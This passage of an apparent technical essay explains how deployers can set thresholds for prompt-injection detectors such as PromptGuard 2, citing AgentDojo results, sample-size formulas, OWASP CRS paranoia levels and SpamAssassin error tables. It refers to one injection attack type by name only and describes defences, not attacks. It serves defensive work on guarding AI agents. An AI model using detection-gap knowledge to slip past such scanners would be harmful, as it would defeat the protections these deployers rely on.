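Every detector here makes the agent lose the same 3% of tasks, so a badly placed threshold can't explain a low score. AgentDojo's tasks have about 3.5 tool outputs each, so if false alarms are independent, a 3% loss means flagging roughly 0.9% of harmless outputs. That is close to the 1% false-positive rate at which Liu compared detectors, and Liu also found PromptGuard 2 far ahead of Protect AI's detector.

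These results come from Meta, which made the top three detectors, chose the competitors and ran the test. The test used only one type of attack, known as "important instructions", and Chennabasappa and colleagues warn that PromptGuard 2 may not be enough against more varied attacks. Meta doesn't publish the thresholds it used, so a deployer can't copy them.

The same test suggests that a threshold is worth tuning once the detector is good. In another result from these recordings, the larger PromptGuard 2 reduced successful attacks by 57% and utility by 1.5%. If the two results differ only in the threshold, changing it raised the share of attacks prevented from 57% to 81.2% and doubled the loss of utility. Tuning the threshold offered no such gains for Shire and Kim's DeBERTa on hard-benign prompts.

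The smaller model's apparent lead in AUC may come from a misprint in the LlamaFirewall paper. The paper gives the larger PromptGuard 2 an AUC of 0.98 on English prompts, but the model card lists 0.998. If the card is right, the larger model is better on that measure as well.

### Choosing a threshold from real traffic

A deployer can do something similar without a benchmark. For example, a shop that receives 5,000 messages a day could log the detector's score for each message for a month without blocking anything, then draw 10,000 of those messages at random.

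Next, the shop decides how many false alarms its staff can review. If they have time to read 25 a day, the maximum false-positive rate is 25 ÷ 5,000, or 0.5%. A shop with several scanners has to divide those 25 false alarms among them.

At 0.5%, the scanner may flag 50 of the 10,000 messages. The shop sorts the scores from highest to lowest and uses the 51st as its threshold, so exactly 50 messages score above it (if there are no ties). For *n* harmless messages and a target rate *F*, the threshold is the score in position *n·F* + 1. Suppose the shop's threshold is 0.83.

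The log will contain some real attacks, mostly among the highest-scoring messages. If one message in a thousand is an attack, there will be about ten. Staff should read the top 100 or so messages and remove the attacks before counting. Skipping this step does limited harm at a target of 0.5%. At 0.1%, all ten messages above the threshold could be attacks, and the threshold would then be too high to catch anything else.

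The shop then runs known attacks through the scanner at 0.83. If it catches 150 out of 200, the detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 80%. This estimate only applies to attacks like those in the sample, but it shows whether the threshold is usable. If the scanner catches ten of the 200, the shop should stop adjusting the threshold and look for another detector. Meta suggests an intermediate step, training PromptGuard 2 further on the application's own prompts.

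The shop chose the threshold to fit the first 10,000 messages, so it needs to test that threshold on another 10,000. It should expect about 50 false alarms again, though chance alone could produce anywhere from 30 to 70.

The shop has to repeat these steps whenever the detector changes. It can reuse the saved messages, so the second time takes an afternoon, most of it spent reading the new top 100. It should also collect new messages from time to time, since a sample from December may not resemble what customers write in June.

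### How many harmless messages does this take?

The number depends on the target rate and on how precisely the deployer wants to know it. To measure a false-positive rate *F* to within a fraction *r* of its own value, with 95% confidence, the deployer needs roughly

n = (1.96 ÷ r)² × (1 − F) ÷ F

harmless messages:

| Purpose | Target of 1% | Target of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is below the target, if no message is flagged | 299 | 2,995 |
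| Measure the rate to within half its value | about 1,500 | about 15,400 |
| Measure the rate to within a fifth of its value | about 9,500 | about 96,000 |

Checking a false-alarm target that is ten times lower takes about ten times as many messages. With 872 prompts from public collections, Shire and Kim could put Protect AI's rate between 6.5% and 10.1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, the same prompts would produce about one false alarm on average, and often none.

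The shop with 5,000 messages a day collects 96,000 in less than three weeks, and staff only need to check the 100 or so that the scanner flags. A company whose internal assistant gets 200 messages a day would need 16 months to collect that many, so it should settle for a 1% target or a rougher estimate.

The formula assumes that the messages are independent. If 2,000 of them come from one customer's automated order form, they give the deployer little more information than one copy would.

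### Sensitivity levels

Most deployers won't do this work, so maintainers could, for example, offer named levels instead of a bare number. Cloudflare calls its three suggested thresholds "strict", "moderate" and "conservative", and Lakera has four levels.

Web security has used such levels for years. The OWASP Core Rule Set (CRS) is a collection of rules that deployers run in a web application firewall to detect attacks on websites. The CRS project's *Paranoia Levels* describes four levels, each adding rules to the one before. Level 1 is meant for everybody and should rarely cause a false alarm. Level 2 suits an online shop that holds customer data, and level 3 is for a service like online banking. At level 4, the rules detect almost every possible attack but also flag a lot of legitimate traffic.

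According to the CRS project's *what are the paranoia levels*, level 1 is the default. Some level 2 rules were on by default in version 2, but the project removed them from the default in version 3 because of common complaints about false positives. So there is at least one well-documented case of complaints making a security default more lenient, but nobody has yet shown this for a guardrail package.

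These levels are more useful than a list of thresholds because the project describes what kind of website each level is for and how much work it will bring. At level 1, the project asks users to report any false positive on GitHub. At level 3, it expects false positives and tells users to learn how to write exceptions. At level 4, handling false positives can take many weeks, and the project warns that skipping this work could lead a frustrated owner to turn the rules off altogether.

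CRS also lets a deployer run rules from a higher level than the one it uses for blocking. The extra rules log their matches without affecting visitors, so the deployer can deal with false alarms before raising the blocking level. A guardrail package could copy this with two thresholds, one for blocking and a lower one for logging. The deployer could then see what a stricter setting would flag while keeping its current protection.

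The names of levels can mislead. Cloudflare's "conservative" setting sounds cautious, but it blocks the fewest prompts. Levels also need to be based on measurements. netnea's *OWASP ModSecurity Core Rules Paranoia Mode*, an early proposal for the CRS levels, grades rules by their expected false positives, with the caveat that "our knowledge is only very coarse". Neither Cloudflare nor the CRS project gives error rates for its levels.

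More importantly, a higher CRS level adds rules that can detect attacks the existing ones can't, whereas offering three thresholds on one detector adds no new way of recognising an attack. If the detector's scores are as polarised as DeBERTa's, thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 would flag nearly the same prompts.

Deployers may not be able to choose the threshold. The CRS project complains that some vendors who build its rules into their products don't let customers set the level, and wrappers around guardrail detectors could have the same restriction.

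### Published error tables

SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, adds up points from many rules and treats an email as spam once the total reaches a required score. The default is 5, both in MetaCPAN's copy of the manual for version 2.52 and in *user prefs.template* in the project's current source code.

Apache SpamAssassin's *Mail SpamAssassin Conf* calls its default threshold of 5 "quite aggressive" and suitable for a single user. The manual for version 3.4.4, hosted by Ubuntu, recommends a score such as 8 or 10 for internet providers. The old manual on MetaCPAN also advises against deleting spam automatically and recommends a score of at least 15 for anyone who does. These few sentences suggest thresholds for different deployers and actions, and none of the five guardrail packages has guidance as useful beside its threshold.

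Apache SpamAssassin also publishes error rates. According to its *FP%/FN% Percentages*, releases since about version 2.30 have included a table of results. In the example it gives, SpamAssassin flagged 0.03% of legitimate emails and missed 2.47% of spam at the default threshold.

The tables even state how bad a false alarm is. They include a score called TCR, and its value in the example matches this formula:

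TCR = spam emails ÷ (50 × false positives + missed spam) = 27,908 ÷ (50 × 9 + 688) = 24.5.

One wrongly flagged email therefore counts as much as 50 missed ones. A deployer who disagrees with that ratio can tell which way to move the threshold. No guardrail maintainer gives such a ratio for its default threshold.

The tables also show how far error rates can move under a fixed threshold. With the threshold at 5, Apache's *stats set1* for August 2019 lists 0.107% of legitimate emails flagged and 8.2% of spam missed. Two years later, with the same threshold, it lists 0.533% and 12.5%. The test emails differed, so the filter may not have got worse, but anyone relying on the 2019 rates in 2021 would have expected about a fifth of the false alarms found in the 2021 test.

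Maintainers would need labelled data to produce a new table for each release. The 2019 table covers over a million emails with known labels. Guardrail maintainers are unlikely to have that many labelled prompts from real applications, and people's conversations with a chatbot are hard to publish. But 10,000 harmless prompts of each kind would be enough to measure a rate of 1% fairly well. Readers may trust such a table too much, but at present they have to trust a number without one.

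### No default at all

A maintainer could also, with no downside to themselves, provide no default and require users to set the threshold. This avoids giving a delivery company and a bank the same value without telling them.

Removing the default threshold doesn't work well on its own, because a sample value such as OpenAI's 0.7 becomes the default in practice. Removing the sample value as well would push deployers towards 0.5 or whatever value they find in somebody else's code.

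Deployers would do better to set a false-positive rate than a threshold, because they can work out how many false alarms they can tolerate but have no way of knowing what a score of 0.7 means. The package could include a command that takes a target rate and a file of harmless messages, scores the messages, and writes the matching threshold into the configuration. Deployers would run it again on the same file after an update.

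New applications have no harmless messages to put in the file. The package could log messages without blocking them until the deployer had collected enough, but then some deployers would never run the command, and their scanners would never block anything.
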